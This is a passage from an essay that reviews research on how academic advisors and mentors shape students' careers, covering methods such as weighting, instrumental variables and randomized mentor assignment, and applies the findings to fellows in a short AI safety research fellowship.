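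Students' choice of advisor may have been related to patenting, so the researchers adjusted for this. One of their methods estimates each student's chance of ending up with an advisor who patents, based on what is known about the student, and gives more weight to unlikely matches. A student with an 80% chance who gets such an advisor has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, while one with a 20% chance who does has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, because that student stands in for many similar students who didn't. After weighting, students with and without patenting advisors should look alike on every recorded trait.

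Unrecorded traits could still differ, so Liu and colleagues also used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether a student patents only by affecting which advisor the student gets. In a fellowship, a mentor's sudden withdrawal might serve, since it would move fellows to another stream for reasons unrelated to their own views. Both methods indicated that advisors passed on their attitude to patenting, and qualitative evidence supported this. The agreement is helpful because the instrumental variable depends on an assumption that researchers can defend but never fully prove.

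The same idea could improve a study of fellows' beliefs. Someone who joins an interpretability stream chose it for interpretability, so agreement with the mentor on that subject is weak evidence of influence. They are less likely to have chosen it for the mentor's opinion on whether safety researchers should work at AI companies. If fellows' answers to that question moved toward their mentor's, that would be stronger evidence of influence, though not conclusive, because many applicants have read their mentor's posts for years and know the mentor's views on much more than the research topic.

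Random assignment would remove the bias that arises when mentors and students choose each other. In *Social Influence in Career Choice*, Eesley and Wang randomly assigned students in an entrepreneurship class to mentors who either were or weren't entrepreneurs. Students with entrepreneur mentors were more likely to go into entrepreneurial careers, especially if their parents weren't entrepreneurs. These students weren't scientists, but the experiment is the best evidence here that fairly brief contact with a mentor can change someone's career.

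### What carries over to a twelve-week fellowship

In Rosenfeld and Maksimov's data, the typical PhD lasted four years, about 17 times as long as a 12-week program. Even with a year-long extension, a fellow gets less than a third of that time. If Ding and colleagues are right that overlap helps because students absorb hard-to-explain know-how, a fellow leaves the main program with much less of it than a PhD graduate has. Continuing in the same topic would then bring a smaller advantage at first, though it would also give the fellow a chance to learn the rest. Influence on career choice may take much less time, as the entrepreneurship class suggests.

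Academic scientists also have to prove their independence, which many fellows don't. A new professor has to run a separate lab and convince a tenure committee that their ideas are their own. A fellow who joins their mentor's team at an AI company may never have to do this, and writing more papers with the mentor is part of the job. The penalty for joint papers, which is uncertain even among professors, is therefore a poor reason to turn down such a job. It matters more to fellows who want to lead their own agenda, and they would be wise to produce at least one piece of work without their mentor.

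The long time spans are another problem, because MATS is only about five years old and none of its fellows has had a ten-year career since, let alone a thirty-year one. In chemistry or physics, a mentor's main topics also usually last long enough for researchers to measure how far a student's work is from them. That is harder in alignment, where an agenda can change within two years, as Nanda's did.

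Citations are a poor measure of success in this field. A software library that hundreds of researchers use, or a memo that changes how a government checks an AI agreement, may attract fewer citations than a modest paper in a crowded area such as interpretability, whether or not that paper makes anyone safer. Ding and colleagues' funding results apply somewhat better. Fellows also need grants and jobs, and their evaluators also look for experience with the topic, although a fellow can win a grant for an agenda that turns out to be useless.

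The most useful finding for fellows is that staying close to a mentor early on did no visible long-term harm. Zeng and colleagues found none over 20 years, and Ding and colleagues found benefits over ten. A fellow who likes their first topic can probably spend another year or two on it without harming their career. The results on shared collaborators also fit what MATS alumni report about the value of their peers, and keeping in touch with them takes little effort even after a change of topic.

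Research on later mentors makes the choice of a first one look less final. Liénard and colleagues (2018) studied nearly 19,000 researchers, with an emphasis on neuroscience. *Exploring the identity development of the budding neuroscientist at postgraduate level* reports their finding that postdoctoral mentors mattered more to trainees' success than graduate mentors did, largely because trainees combined what they had learned from both. In *A genealogical approach to academic success*, Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020) studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields, and measured success by how many PhD students each went on to supervise. Scientists with several supervisors did better than those with one. Those whose supervisors had very different expertise were more likely to end up with many students, but also more likely to end up with none.

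These studies have the same selection problems as the others, because people who find a second good mentor may already be doing well. But they give a fellow who is happy with their first stream a reason to look for a second mentor during the extension, preferably one with different expertise that still applies to the same project.
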